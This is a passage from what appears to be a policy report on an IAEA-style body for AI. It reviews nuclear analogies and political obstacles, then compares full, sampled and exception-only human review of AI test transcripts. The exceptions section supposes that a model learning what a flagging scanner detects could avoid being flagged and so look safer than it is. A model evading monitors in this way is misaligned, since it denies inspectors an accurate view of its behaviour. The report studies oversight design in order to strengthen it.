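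Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Common criticisms of an IAEA for AI were that the IAEA itself has trouble with enforcement, software is hard to monitor, AI develops quickly, private companies lead its development, and people disagree about the risks. Hatz rightly answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ, because learning that a nuclear method would fail for AI is itself a lesson. But the review left out works that did not make recommendations or engage closely with a nuclear case, so it probably overrepresents people who find the comparison useful.

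*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) cites earlier research that found that no single precedent fits perfectly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) says that anyone proposing such a regime must specify what it would certify, what would trigger closer scrutiny and how the response would escalate. For model testing, the certificate might cover one version of a model with named tools. An unexplained gap between declared and measured scores could trigger more tests, and a refusal to explain it could go to a board.

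Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. The political obstacles are at least as large as the technical ones. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for global cooperation on safety standards. The day before, President Trump had said that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI counterpart of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

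### Three ways to use human reviewers

If governments did agree to automatic testing, they would have to decide how much of the output people should read. They could require people to review all of it, a random sample, or only what software flags. In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 transcripts are faulty. Suppose a scanner finds seven of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990, and that people take ten minutes to review each transcript and recognise every fault they see.

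| People review | Transcripts read | Hours | Faulty transcripts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 1,667 | 10 |
| A random sample | 2,590 | 432 | 2.6 on average |
| Only exceptions | 207 | 35 | 7 |

The best argument for reviewing everything is that people can notice faults that nobody thought to program the scanner to detect. Full review also makes someone responsible for each result. The strongest objection is volume. One person could read this batch in a year, but the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would take about 8 million hours to read at one minute each. Reviewers under that pressure would probably start approving results without reading them. Full review is practical for a small, serious test such as AISI's 122 runs.

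Of the three, only a random sample lets the inspectorate estimate how many faults remain without reading every transcript. The company also cannot adapt its behaviour to the selection if the inspectorate draws the sample after the runs have finished. But sampling is a poor way to find a rare disaster, because any particular transcript has a 74% chance of going unread when the inspectorate reads 2,590 of 10,000.

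Reviewing only exceptions finds the most faults per hour, which is why the IAEA's camera software works this way. But nobody looks at the three faulty transcripts the scanner missed. A company or a model that learned what the scanner looks for could also avoid being flagged. The inspectorate would then see fewer flags and might conclude that the model had become safer.

The most sensible arrangement, again by inference, is to review all the exceptions and a random sample of everything else. Reading about 290 unflagged transcripts would add about 48 hours and give a 95% chance of finding at least one fault if the scanner had missed 100, but only about a 9% chance if it had missed three. Raising that 9% to 95% would mean reading nearly 6,200 transcripts. The small sample is therefore a test of the scanner, and the inspectorate would still need monitoring that blocks dangerous actions while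 the model runs. If reviewers found a fault in the sample, they should work out why the scanner missed it and search the whole batch again before anyone signs the result.
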